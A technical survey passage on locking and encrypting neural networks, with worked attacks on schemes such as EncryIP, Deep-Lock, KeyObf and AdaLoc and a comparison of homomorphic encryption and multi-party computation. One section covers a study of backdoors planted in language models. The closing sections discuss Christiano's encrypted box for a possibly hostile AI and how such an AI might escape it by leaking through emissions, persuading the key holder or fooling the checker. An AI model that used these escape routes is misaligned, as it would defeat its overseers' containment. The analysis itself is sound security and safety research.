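Only the local network needs training, which takes four to five minutes on a laptop. The organisation scrambles some pictures whose classes it knows, collects the cloud's scores and trains the local network on them. The idea is that consistent scrambling should give similar pictures similar scores, even if the highest scores are for absurd classes.

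The local network reached 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 77.7% for the cloud classifier on unscrambled pictures. On CIFAR-10, the local network reached 86.5% and the cloud classifier 93.3%. With only ten ImageNet classes, the local network's accuracy rose to 95.5%. Savransky and colleagues explain that when the cloud has many more classes than the organisation needs, its scores can describe each one in more detail.

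The encoder offers a simpler explanation. Its 2,048 numbers come from the original picture and never pass through the scrambler or the cloud. In the ImageNet tests, the encoder was a network already trained to recognise the same 1,000 classes. The organisation could put a new last layer on it and classify its pictures without the cloud, and that would also be easier with ten classes than with 1,000. In another test, the cloud classifier had been trained only on the classes of CIFAR-100, and the pictures came from ten ImageNet classes not among them. Accuracy was 96%, but the encoder had been trained on all of ImageNet. Savransky and colleagues report no test of the local network with the encoder's numbers alone, so their results do not show that the cloud contributes anything.

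This gap also matters for secrecy. Scores that carry no information about the class are secret but useless. If the cloud's scores do carry it, an attacker with a few dozen labelled pictures per class could train a similar network to read the class from the scores. Savransky and colleagues found that about 35 pictures per class were nearly enough to train their own network.

Their secrecy tests do not settle the question. The cloud's top class for a scrambled picture matched its top class for the original only 0.07% of the time. But a fixed derangement, which always replaces each class with the same different class, would score 0% on this test, and anyone could still decode it by counting how often each code appears. They also plotted the score lists for two classes in two dimensions, and the points for the scrambled pictures of both classes mixed together. Such a plot can easily hide a difference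 between lists of 1,000 scores.

Savransky and colleagues based their limit on reusing a key on an attempt to reconstruct scrambled images. They gave a neural network 13,500 pairs of original and scrambled images from 100 classes, and its reconstructions were incomprehensible. They subtracted the 4,500 images that training the local network may use and concluded that a key is safe for another 9,000 images. But a better network might succeed with the same 13,500 pairs. The attack also tried to recover the whole image, which is much harder than recovering its class.

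### Encrypting the training labels

EncryIP (Mu and colleagues, AAAI 2024) protects the model's owner instead of the user. The owner trains the model once and issues several keys that each decrypt the same labels, which avoids the expense of training a separate version for each customer.

The encryption is a simplified form of the Cramer–Shoup scheme. It works in a group of q elements, where q is a prime number. Mu and colleagues do not specify a particular group, but the integers modulo 23 contain one with q = 11. Its elements are the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

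2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

After that the list repeats, so exponents wrap around at 11. The scheme has four algorithms:

- **Gen** makes the keys. It takes a generator g₁, picks a secret t and sets g₂ = g₁ᵗ. It picks the first customer's secret key (a, b) and computes h = g₁ᵃ × g₂ᵇ. The public key is (g₁, g₂, h). For each further customer it picks a new b and chooses a so that h stays the same.
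- **Enc** encrypts a message m. It picks a random r and returns three numbers: u₁ = g₁ʳ, u₂ = g₂ʳ and u₃ = hʳ × m.
- **Dec** recovers the message as u₃ / (u₁ᵃ × u₂ᵇ).
- **Fake** makes a malformed ciphertext by using different exponents for u₁ and u₂ and a random u₃. Each customer's key decrypts it to a different message.

For example, if g₁ = 2 and t = 3, then g₂ = 8. With the secret key (4, 5), h = 2⁴ × 8⁵ = 3. If 18 stands for "dog", encrypting it with r = 7 gives u₁ = 2⁷ = 13, u₂ = 8⁷ = 12 and u₃ = 3⁷ × 18 = 13, so the ciphertext is (13, 12, 13). The customer decrypts it by computing 13⁴ × 12⁵ = 2 and then 13 / 2 = 18, because 2 × 18 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. A second customer with the key (2, 2) also gets 18.

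A classifier cannot train on such a triple directly, so EncryIP converts each number into a row of q digits, all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position in the group. When the eleven elements are sorted by size, 13 is ninth and 12 is eighth, so the label for "dog" becomes three rows with a 1 in the ninth, eighth and ninth places. These rows are joined into one list of 33 numbers, so the network has 33 outputs instead of ten. Mu and colleagues encrypt each class only once, so every picture of a dog has the same list.

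When the finished model classifies a picture, the software takes the positions of the three highest outputs and converts them back into a ciphertext. It then picks a new random r and multiplies the ciphertext's three numbers by g₁ʳ, g₂ʳ and hʳ, which produces a different ciphertext of the same class. With r = 1, (13, 12, 13) becomes (3, 4, 16), which also decrypts to 18.

Mu and colleagues found that protected networks lost almost no accuracy when used with the correct key. A protected ResNet18, a standard network, scored 90.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.30% without protection, and 61.78% on ImageNet, compared with 62.31%. The largest drop in their tests was under two percentage points. Preparing a CIFAR-100 model for three customers took 66 minutes, compared with 170 minutes for a competing method that had to train three times.

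To trace a leak, the owner adds an arbitrary picture to the training data and labels it with a fake ciphertext. For example, the key (4, 5) decrypts the ciphertext (2, 18, 13) to 18, while the key (2, 2) decrypts it to 16, so a suspicious copy's answer to this picture identifies the customer. The method identified the correct customer in at least 97% of trials.

### Why eleven elements are too few

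EncryIP's security theorem requires the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem to be hard in the chosen group. Anyone who can solve discrete logarithms, which means finding the exponent that turns one element into another, can break Diffie–Hellman, according to slides from the University of Oxford. Cryptographers therefore use groups so large that nobody can find the exponents. But Mu and colleagues set q to the smallest prime that is at least the number of classes, which is 11 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 101 for CIFAR-100 and 1,009 for ImageNet. In their proof, they also treat an event of probability 1/q as negligible, although this probability is 9% when q = 11.

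The attacks below follow from these published parameters by calculation. An attacker who knows the public key (2, 8, 3) looks for the exponent that turns 2 into 3. There are at most ten to try, and 8 works because 2⁸ = 3. This gives the attacker a working secret key, (8, 0), which decrypts the dog's ciphertext because 13⁸ × 12⁰ = 2 and 13 / 2 = 18. A person could forge this key with pencil and paper, although Mu and colleagues argue that the theorem makes forging a key hard. For ImageNet, a computer would need at most 1,008 attempts.

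The attacker can get the public key from the deployed software. Mu and colleagues' description of the deployment process, Algorithm 2, does not list the key as an input, but the step that randomises each answer multiplies by powers of g₁, g₂ and h, which make up the public key. Any copy of the software that performs this step must therefore contain the key.

Withholding the public key would not help much. Both halves of a secret key lie between 0 and 10, so there are only 121 pairs. The attacker can run the model on one picture of a dog and see which pairs decrypt the result to "dog". The attacker only needs to try the eleven pairs of the form (a, 0), because one of them always works.

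An attacker who can repeat a query does not need a key. The randomising step makes every ciphertext of a class equally likely, including the one with exponent 0, which leaves the class unencrypted. For the dog, this ciphertext is (1, 1, 18). It comes up once in eleven runs on average, and any key decrypts it correctly. A wrong key should therefore give the right class about 8% or 9% of the time on ten-class tasks. Mu and colleagues report 0.06% on MNIST and 0.75% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, and their description of the method does not explain the difference.

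The small group undermines tracing too. Each customer needs a different b, so a ten-class model can have at most eleven customers. The forged key (8, 0) decrypts the fake ciphertext to 12, which matches neither customer in the example. An attacker who also finds that 2³ = 8 knows t, can list all eleven valid keys, and can frame a customer by using that customer's key. Two customers who compare keys can calculate t with a single division, however large the group is. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that customers do not collude.

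A larger q would prevent the search for exponents, but the conversion into rows makes a larger q impractical. The network needs 3q outputs, and at the sizes cryptographers use, q has dozens of digits. Mu and colleagues could encode the ciphertext more compactly, for example in binary digits. The network would still output one fixed ciphertext per class, because the randomising happens afterwards, in separate software. A thief with the model file can skip that step, read the network's outputs directly, and decode them using one correctly classified picture of each class, whatever the size of the group.

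## Can a copied model be made useless without the key?

EncryIP leaves the thief with a working classifier and encodes only its outputs. Other methods try to make the classifier itself fail without the key. The owner can scramble the training images, scramble or withhold some of the network's weights, or put a check between the network and the user. Such a method succeeds if a thief does no better with the stolen file than without it. This test is stricter than requiring a low score with the wrong key, because a thief who has some labelled images can always train a new network.

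### Shuffling the pixels

*Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes the simplest method. The owner cuts every training image into square blocks, lists the values in each block, and rearranges every list in the same secret order. If the order is (3, 1, 4, 2), a block with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes 30, 10, 40 and 20. Authorized users rearrange their own images the same way.

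A 4-by-4-pixel block holds 48 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That allows 48! keys, a number with 62 digits. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 95.45% without protection. With 4-pixel blocks, it scored 92.26% with the right key and 20.01% with a wrong one. Blocks of 2 pixels gave 94.70% and 25.84%, but they allow only 479 million keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. Blocks of 8 pixels gave 86.98% and 14.98%.

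Even a wrong key gives accuracy above the chance level of 10%, probably because shuffling the numbers within a small block changes neither their average nor the block's place in the picture. Submitting ordinary photographs to the 4-pixel model without the key gave 27.11% accuracy. Accuracy without the key was higher on ImageNet, even though it has 1,000 classes. The same two researchers, MaungMaung and Kiya, tested a ResNet-50 on it in 2021 and got 72.41% with the right key and 32.98% on ordinary photographs. Starting from pre-trained weights may be part of the reason. When they also inverted a secret selection of the pixel values, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 0.25%, while accuracy with the right key fell only to 72.15%.

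The number of possible keys is a poor measure of how strong the protection is, since a nearly correct key works nearly as well as the correct one. Swapping two entries of the right key lowered accuracy by an average of 1.79 percentage points with 4-pixel blocks and 0.31 points with 8-pixel blocks. A thief can therefore search for the key by trial and error. MaungMaung and Kiya started from a random key, tried each of the 1,128 possible swaps once, and kept those that raised accuracy. The resulting key gave only 25.66% accuracy. Against a variant that encrypts selected pixel values instead of shuffling them, the same search reached 80.97%, compared with 92.29% for the right key. The search was guided only by accuracy. A thief with the model's weights could also use gradients to improve every part of a guessed key at once, but MaungMaung and Kiya did not test that.

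*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* describes a variant in which the owner shuffles the arrays that pass between the network's layers instead of shuffling the image.

### Encrypting every weight

Deep-Lock works on a finished network and needs no training. The owner chooses a master key, derives a separate key k for each weight w, and replaces the weight with

w′ = S(w ⊕ k)

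Here w is the weight in binary, and S is the S-box of AES, a standard cipher. An S-box is a fixed table that replaces each byte with another. The user supplies the master key with every query, and the software reverses both steps.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay locked three small image networks with between 86,166 and 1,250,858 weights. They trained one on MNIST, one on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and one on CIFAR-10. Each network was as accurate as before with the right key, but average accuracy across 100 random wrong keys was at chance level.

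The S-box adds little secrecy because it is public, so a thief can reverse it and obtain w ⊕ k for every weight. The protection then depends on the individual keys, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay derive with AES's key schedule, a procedure for expanding one key into the few that the cipher uses internally. They do not explain how they extend it to a million weights. If they keep running it from a 128-bit key, each 32-bit piece can be calculated from the four before it. A thief who knew four neighbouring 32-bit weights could then calculate all the others. The thief could know those four if the owner had built on a public model and left one layer unchanged. A generator meant for long streams of keys would avoid the problem.

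### Splitting a correction factor

KeyObf rescales parts of the network and withholds some of the numbers needed to undo the change. For example, a neuron with weight 2 and offset 1 turns the input 3 into 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The owner multiplies the weight and offset by 0.5, so the neuron now computes 1 × 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so a later step can restore the 7 by multiplying by 2.

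If the file contained that 2, a thief could use it too. KeyObf therefore splits the 2 into two factors, such as 0.1 and 20, and stores only the 0.1. An authorised user's key supplies the 20, which gives 3.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 7, while a thief without the key gets 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Shrinking every number in a layer by the same factor might do little harm, since the highest score could remain the highest. KeyObf can therefore use a different key factor for each channel (one of the arrays a layer produces). In ResNet56, a 56-layer network, this meant 352 key factors at ten places.

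Song and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-100. Average accuracy was 71.39% before locking and 71.38% with the right key, but average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The software does not run with a wrong key. When they simulated an attacker who bypasses this restriction, a version without the split factors worked normally, but the full version produced invalid output.

The researchers then let an attacker guess the missing factors. The attacker knew how many there were and that each lay between 10 and 50, had 100 labelled images, and could test 2,000 combinations. The attacker's average accuracy was 68.2% with ten factors, one for each of the ten places, 52.6% with 44 factors, 7.2% with 88, and 1.9% with all 352.

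Every customer receives the same key factors in a file encrypted with that customer's own key, so the owner can add a customer without changing the model. But a customer who decrypts the file can publish 352 numbers that unlock every copy, and the owner cannot identify the leaker from these numbers, as it could from a leaked EncryIP key.

### Replacing the answer with garbage

Ngo and colleagues leave the network intact and check the user's signing key separately. The user submits a batch of images with the key. The system signs the first image with that key and verifies the signature. If verification fails, the system hashes a small corner of each image, turning those pixels into a random-looking number that determines a class. It then swaps that class's score with the highest score.

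A ResNet-18 scored 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with a valid key and 9.91% without one. On ImageNet the figures were 80.11% and 0.09%. Accuracy without a valid key was at chance level on both datasets.

These results count only the winning class. The published algorithm returns the whole list of scores, and an outsider who sees that list can work out the right answer without a key. The outsider submits the same picture twice, changing one pixel in the corner so that the hash selects a different class:

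| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Reply when the hash selects dog | 20% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Reply when the hash selects fox | 8% | 20% | 70% | 2% |

Cat's score changes between the two replies even though cat is never the top-scoring class, so cat must be the true answer. The designers' proofs are about forging a signature, which this attack does not require. Returning only the top-scoring class, without the scores, would stop the attack.

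### Keys that survive an update

Owners often retrain a network on new data, and the new weights can undo a lock. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, address this with AdaLoc. They rank the neurons or filters in each layer by the total size of their weights, set the top 5% to zero in the distributed copy, and use the missing values as the key. Later updates change only these values, so customers receive a new key instead of a new network, and the distributed copy stays useless without the key.

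To test this, they locked a ResNet-152 trained on MNIST and then retrained it for other tasks. On CIFAR-100, the network locked with AdaLoc scored 88.88% with the key and 1.02% without it. Networks locked with three older methods and retrained the same way scored between 76.26% and 87.01% without the key. The older locks seem to have failed because the locked network learned the new task without needing the missing values, so the owner's retraining had the same effect as a retraining attack.

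AdaLoc also worked on text classifiers. Without the key, the language model BERT's accuracy at sorting news into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, and they caution that such models may not have a small, stable set of decisive weights.

The table compares the main results. For AdaLoc, the unprotected figure is for a network retrained in the ordinary way.

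| Lock | Data and network | Unprotected | Right key | Wrong or no key | What the tested attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, 4-pixel blocks | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.45% | 92.26% | 20.01% | Weights, method, up to 2% of the training images (20% in 2021) |
| Deep-Lock | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, small networks | Not stated as a number | Same as unprotected | Chance level | Encrypted weights, method, 10% of the training images |
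| KeyObf | CIFAR-100, average of six networks | 71.39% | 71.38% | Refuses to run | Ability to try key factors, 100 labelled images |
| Signature check | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.26% | 92.26% | 9.91% | Queries only |
| AdaLoc | CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 87.35% | 88.88% | 1.02% | Locked weights, up to 20% of the training images |

### Retraining the stolen copy

Someone who has the weights can keep training them. AprilPyone and Kiya had an attacker retrain the shuffled model with a new key of their choosing, using part of the CIFAR-10 training set. With 100 images, the 4-pixel model reached 13.33% accuracy, less than the attacker would get by submitting ordinary photographs without retraining. With 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set, it reached 45.46%. In the 2021 tests, 10,000 images brought it to 86.31%, about six points below its accuracy with the correct key. Combining shuffling with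 two other transformations lowered that only to 83.27%.

The designers call the lock robust because the retrained model performs worse than the original, but this does not show whether the stolen weights helped the thief. Testing that would require comparing the retrained model with a new network trained on the same 10,000 images, and the designers report no such comparison alongside these figures.

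Deep-Lock appears to resist retraining much better than an earlier lock, HPNN. Alam and Mukhopadhyay gave an attacker 10% of the training data, and the retrained Deep-Lock networks stayed at chance level. With the same share of the data, attackers had retrained HPNN-protected networks to 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Scrambling a weight's bits can turn a small number into an enormous one, and training from such a starting point is likely to fail. The test therefore suggests that the encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key. But a sensible thief would discard them and start again with ordinary random weights, and the test does not show that this thief would be limited to chance-level accuracy.

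The AdaLoc results need the same caution. When Wang and colleagues gave an attacker 20% of the training data, retraining restored accuracy to at most 26.6% on CIFAR-10, 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. The small on-device model in the Roulette experiments reached 32.17% on CIFAR-10 with about half as much data. The attacker would therefore have done better by ignoring the stolen file, so the test is little evidence of what a capable thief could do. That thief would have about 95% of the weights intact, and zeros would mark where the missing ones belong. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc selects its key.

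Song and colleagues did not test retraining. Their search used only a measure of how good each guess was, without looking inside the network. A thief who has the weights can compute a gradient for all 352 factors at once and adjust them as in ordinary training, which should make the search much easier. KeyObf makes the weights harder to obtain by hiding them in the program's compiled code, but a tool that inspects the program while it runs still extracted 48.9% of them.

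### Taking the key from an authorised run

Removing the check defeats the signature scheme but not Deep-Lock, KeyObf or AdaLoc, because their files lack numbers that the network needs. However, those numbers have to be present when an authorised user runs the model, and someone who controls the computer, such as a paying customer or an intruder, can copy them then.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay criticise software that checks a licence once and then leaves the unlocked product in memory. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights anew for each query, which they argue makes the model hard to steal. But the processor still has to use the decrypted weights, so an attacker can collect them layer by layer. Copying the master key, which the user supplies with every query, would be simpler. KeyObf also decrypts its factors on the user's device, and its designers leave better protection of the decrypted factors to future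 work. The signature scheme requires users to hand over their signing key, which a signer can normally keep private.

An attacker may also be able to break locks that change the input by comparing inputs before and after the change. With shuffling, one varied photograph is normally enough to work out the secret order, because every block uses the same one. *AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to answer correctly only if the image carries a secret mask, which the user applies by multiplying each pixel by one secret number and adding another. Without the mask, the six networks tested scored between 13.98% and 34.84%. But an attacker who sees two images with and without the mask can solve for both numbers at any pixel where the images differ. Cai and colleagues recognise that attackers can defeat encryption by copying a computer's memory, but their scheme assumes that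 the attacker cannot reach the mask.

### Where a secret can sit

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko studies backdoors, which make a network behave differently when its input meets a secret condition. Many locks have the same structure, with the key as the condition. Kaneko considers a self-contained model, which computes everything from its weights and input without contacting an outside server, so any secret it uses must be in one of those two places.

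If the secret is in the input, an observer who sees all inputs and settings can read it. If it is in the weights, whether an observer can recover it depends on how it got there. Kaneko examines the case in which the trainer puts it there only through the labels of the training examples. The training procedure must then learn the secret condition from those examples, so anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If a condition is too hard to learn from examples, the trainer cannot install it this way either.

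Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the secret was a position in the list, and the backdoor had to respond when the number there was at least 512. The backdoored models recognised the condition in 86% to 94% of new cases, and an investigator's models recognised it in 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the secret was a set of 16 multipliers, and the response depended on the remainder of the weighted sum. The backdoored models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but on new lists neither they nor the investigator's models did better than guessing.

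The result applies to an observer who has the weights, every input and setting, and representative labelled examples. For Deep-Lock, KeyObf and AdaLoc, the key is supplied when the model runs, so this observer sees it too. The result does not cover a thief who has only the locked file and never watches an authorised run. The part about relearning does not apply directly to pixel shuffling, where the key enters training through the images instead of the labels. It also excludes secrets that someone writes directly into the weights, as in some undetectable backdoors.

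### Trusted hardware

Defenders store the key where even the computer's owner cannot read it. Alam and Mukhopadhyay propose a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys, and assume that the attacker cannot extract the key. An ordinary processor would still handle the decrypted weights, so protecting the key alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can run computations in memory other programs cannot read.

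One limit is secure memory, which Wang and colleagues put at about 10 megabytes for such programs. Storing 5% of ResNet-152's roughly 60 million weights takes 12 megabytes at four bytes each, or 6 megabytes at half precision. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 5% would take up 700 megabytes even at half precision. Song and colleagues designed KeyObf to avoid special hardware because customers' devices differ and many have little secure memory.

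Dividing the computation between protected and ordinary memory can also reveal the key. If the protected part in the KeyObf example only multiplied by the secret factor, an attacker who saw 0.35 go in and 7 come out could divide 7 by 0.35 to get the factor, 20. AdaLoc's missing weights would take more work to recover. A neuron with 1,000 of them computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, so if the attacker can see the inputs and the sum, 1,000 sufficiently varied queries give enough equations to solve for every weight. To prevent this, the protected part would have to disguise the numbers it exchanges with the rest of the computer, or run more of the network itself, which takes more secure memory. Song and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which attackers who knew which public model the owner had started from could defeat schemes that divide a network this way.

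Finally, the hardware may leak secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis, along with any other attack that breaks the protected environment or extracts its keys.

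## What does provable encryption offer, and at what cost?

Homomorphic encryption has a proof of secrecy, unlike CSPS or Roulette's secret table, and it needs no special hardware. The user encrypts the input, the provider computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The main drawback is that this process is slow.

### Adding numbers without reading them

Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains a scheme that uses only whole numbers. His version encrypts single bits. The version here works the same way but holds numbers from 0 to 99. The secret key is a large number p, here 10,007. To encrypt a message m, the user picks random numbers r and q and computes

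c = m + 100r + pq

To decrypt, the user divides c by p, takes the remainder, and keeps its last two digits.

With r = 2 and q = 5, the message 3 becomes 50,238. With r = 1 and q = 8, the message 4 becomes 80,160. The provider adds the two and gets 130,398. Dividing that by 10,007 leaves a remainder of 307, and its last two digits give 7. The provider has added 3 and 4 without seeing either number or their sum.

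Gentry calls the remainder, m + 100r, the noise. Decryption works only while the noise is smaller than the key. Adding the two encrypted numbers also added their noises, 203 and 104, but the sum, 307, is still far below the key, 10,007. Multiplying the encrypted numbers multiplies their noises and gives 21,112, which is larger than the key, so the user would decrypt the product as 98 instead of 12. A larger key, such as 1,000,003, would allow this multiplication, but not many more.

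### Running a network on encrypted pictures

A layer's weighted sums need only multiplication and addition. If a neuron has weights 2 and 5 and its inputs are 50,238 and 80,160, the encrypted forms of 3 and 4, the provider computes 2 × 50,238 + 5 × 80,160 = 501,276. This decrypts to 26, which is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4. Weights are usually decimals, so the provider first scales them up to whole numbers. After the last layer, the provider has one encrypted score per class. It can't tell which is highest, so it returns them all. The user decrypts them and picks the highest.

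The weights can be encrypted too. In *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, Gomez, Wilhelm and colleagues (2019) encrypted a trained network's weights so that a software company could install the network on untrusted devices. Anyone who copies the network gets encrypted weights and encrypted answers.

ReLU is harder because it has to know whether a number is negative, and no formula made only of additions and multiplications reproduces it exactly. Gomez and colleagues tried replacing it with x² + 2x, and also tried leaving it out. Other designers approximate an activation function with the first few terms of a series. For the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the first four terms are

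1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

At x = 1 this gives 0.7313, close to the true value of 0.7311, but at x = 4 it gives 2.3, while the true value is 0.98. The network's values therefore have to stay within the range where the substitute is accurate.

These substitutes also increase the computation that deep networks need. Squaring a number roughly doubles the length of its noise, so ten squarings in a row make the noise about a thousand times longer. The user can choose a longer key, but that makes every encrypted number larger and every operation slower.

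Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. Before the noise grows too large, the provider encrypts the encrypted number a second time, under a new key. The user has supplied the old key, encrypted under the new one. The provider can then run the decryption procedure inside the second layer of encryption, which removes the first layer and its noise. This creates some new noise, but if there is less of it than before, the provider can continue. By repeating this step, the provider can run a computation of any length. Bootstrapping is slow because the provider has to carry out every step of decryption on encrypted bits.

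The whole-number scheme is useful mainly for explanation. Gentry suggests that q should have λ⁵ bits, where λ sets the level of security. At the common setting of λ = 128, one encrypted bit would take up more than four gigabytes. Later schemes are far more compact and pack many numbers into one encrypted block.

### What the proof guarantees

Provable encryption offers semantic security, which means that an attacker who sees the encryption of one of two chosen messages can do no better than guess which message it was. Mu and colleagues sought this kind of guarantee for their encrypted labels. Semantic security requires randomized encryption, so that the same message produces a different ciphertext each time.

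For an image classifier, this is much stronger protection than the heuristic schemes offer. The provider cannot recognise a repeated picture, as it can with CSPS, or tell whether two answers name the same class, as it can with Roulette.

The proof assumes that it is hard to find the key p from near multiples of it. In the example, p × 5 = 50,035 and p × 8 = 80,056. Anyone who had both numbers could find p immediately with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The attacker instead has 50,238 and 80,160, which are only near multiples. Gentry and his collaborators proved that breaking the basic scheme is as hard as finding p from such numbers. A computer could try every key when the numbers are this small, but no known method is fast at full size. The version that supports bootstrapping needs a second assumption, because its public key contains a hint about p.

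Current software mostly relies on a different problem, learning with errors. The attacker has to find a set of unknown numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error in its result. Without the errors, the equations would be easy to solve with school algebra. *TAPAS* (2025), which introduces datasets for studying the problem, notes that under certain conditions nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even on a quantum computer.

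Such assumptions can fail. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US government digital signature standard. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. HAWK relied on a different problem from learning with errors, so the attack did not break homomorphic encryption. But as *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains, a security proof shows only that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a certain problem, and that problem may turn out to be easy.

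### Splitting a number between two computers

Secure multi-party computation hides data by dividing it among several parties. To share the number 3 between two servers, a user can send 45 to one and 58 to the other. These add up to 103, and everyone keeps only the last two digits. Each share on its own is a random number. If the user also splits 4 into 90 and 14, the servers can apply the weights 2 and 5 separately:

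| | Share of 3 | Share of 4 | Weighted sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 45 | 90 | 40 |
| Server B | 58 | 14 | 86 |

The user adds 40 and 86 and gets 26, the same answer as before. This secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, but it is lost if the two servers combine their data. In another arrangement, the two parties are the user and the provider.

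ReLU is also difficult here, because neither server can tell from its own share whether the hidden number is negative. The servers have to exchange further messages to find out, and a network applies ReLU many times. According to Alam and colleagues, the protocols available in 2022 needed minutes of computation, several rounds of communication and often hundreds of megabytes of data for each prediction. Some systems combine the two methods.

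### An AI whose answers stay locked

A few writers have proposed encryption for a different purpose, to protect people from the AI itself. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, considered how to run a superintelligent program that might be hostile. Cutting off its network connection might not be enough, he argued, because computers give off heat and radio waves that such a program might learn to exploit. He proposed running it under homomorphic encryption instead:

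1. The operator encrypts the program and its data and runs it without the secret key.
2. The program produces one output, still encrypted, and the operator deletes the program.
3. A simple checking program examines the output, also under encryption, and produces a single encrypted bit meaning "pass" or "fail".
4. The key holder decrypts that bit, and goes further only if it means "pass".

In Christiano's main example, the output is a second AI and whatever the checker needs to certify it as safe. The operator runs this second AI under encryption too and decrypts only what it produces. Christiano later added a more modest use, in which the program solves a problem with only one correct answer, which a computer can verify.

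Christiano's argument for the box relies on semantic security. If the encrypted program could affect the world in a way that a computer could detect, an observer could distinguish it from a harmless encrypted program, which would break the encryption.

Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), built a small demonstration in which he encrypted a network's weights and trained it on unencrypted data. Its predictions and the error measurements from training were both encrypted. He trained one such network on a simple logic problem and another to recognise whether film reviews were positive. The owner could train the network on an untrusted computer without risking its theft, and a human key holder could decrypt either single predictions or the whole network. Trask thought decrypting single predictions seemed safer. He chose an encryption method that was easy to explain and acknowledged it might be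 less secure than the alternatives.

He also suggested that the outside world would look encrypted to the AI, which seems wrong because encryption hides the computation from the people running it without changing the computation. The network responds to a film review just as it would without encryption. A commenter on Christiano's post had argued seven years earlier that an encrypted program still understands its own inputs and outputs. Christiano agreed that the program could try to fool the checker, but said it could do nothing else until somebody used the key.

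### Objections to the encrypted box

Christiano estimated in the comments that, with dedicated hardware and the cryptography of 2010, an encrypted program might run "only a couple billion times slower". He hoped that research could reduce this to a factor of about 100. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary program looks up particular places in memory, but an encrypted one cannot reveal which, so every lookup has to go through the whole memory. Gentry describes the same limit. The commenter added that neural networks largely avoid this problem because they use the same connections for every input. This isn't true of language models that save time by using only some of their weights for each word. Under encryption, the provider would have to run all of them.

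*FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 forum post that its author has since revised, estimates that encryption slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and concludes that nobody will train an advanced AI this way. Its numbers are rough. It says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally, a slowdown of about a billion times or more. It also says that the computation required doubles with every additional step, whereas with Gentry's bootstrapping it grows in proportion to the number of operations. The conclusion doesn't depend on these details, because the post argues that even a tenfold increase in training costs would be too much for a company under competitive pressure, and no one has suggested that encrypted training is close to that.

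Somebody has to hold the key and might decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. Readers of Trask's post worried that a capable AI might persuade the key holder to release it. Christiano proposed destroying the original key and keeping a restricted one that could decrypt only approved outputs. He thought this was probably impossible on ordinary computers but might be possible on quantum ones. He also acknowledged that a computer using the key could leak it through radio emissions.

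*FHE Can't Save Us* also raises the political objection that whoever holds the key to a superintelligent system has enormous power. It suggests dividing the key among many parties, so that several must agree to decrypt anything, and using multi-party computation. The post estimates that this would slow the computation by a further factor of about 100. A commenter proposed using multi-party computation alone, describing it as several orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption.

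Even if the box is secure, its output can do harm once someone decrypts it. Several commenters doubted that anyone could write a reliable test for a safe AI, especially if a hostile superintelligence was trying to pass it. One argued that people able to write such a test would already know enough to build a safe AI. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he agreed that the test was the weak point of his scheme.

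This seems to me the most serious objection, because faster computers would not help with it. The box is most convincing for questions with a single answer that a machine can verify. If several answers would pass verification, the AI can choose which one people see.

### How much faster is CSPS?

Alam and colleagues made two speed comparisons between CSPS and provable methods. In the first, they ran an encrypted network with a single convolutional layer, followed by heavy pooling and one more layer. It was far smaller than the CSPS network, and on everything except MNIST its accuracy was close to chance. They gave these times for classifying each whole dataset, and the ratios follow from them:

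| Dataset | CSPS | Small encrypted network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.56 seconds | 2 hours 46 minutes | 2,200 |
| SVHN | 12.44 seconds | 55 hours 32 minutes | 16,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.58 seconds | 21 hours 20 minutes | 10,100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.07 seconds | 43 hours 53 minutes | 17,400 |

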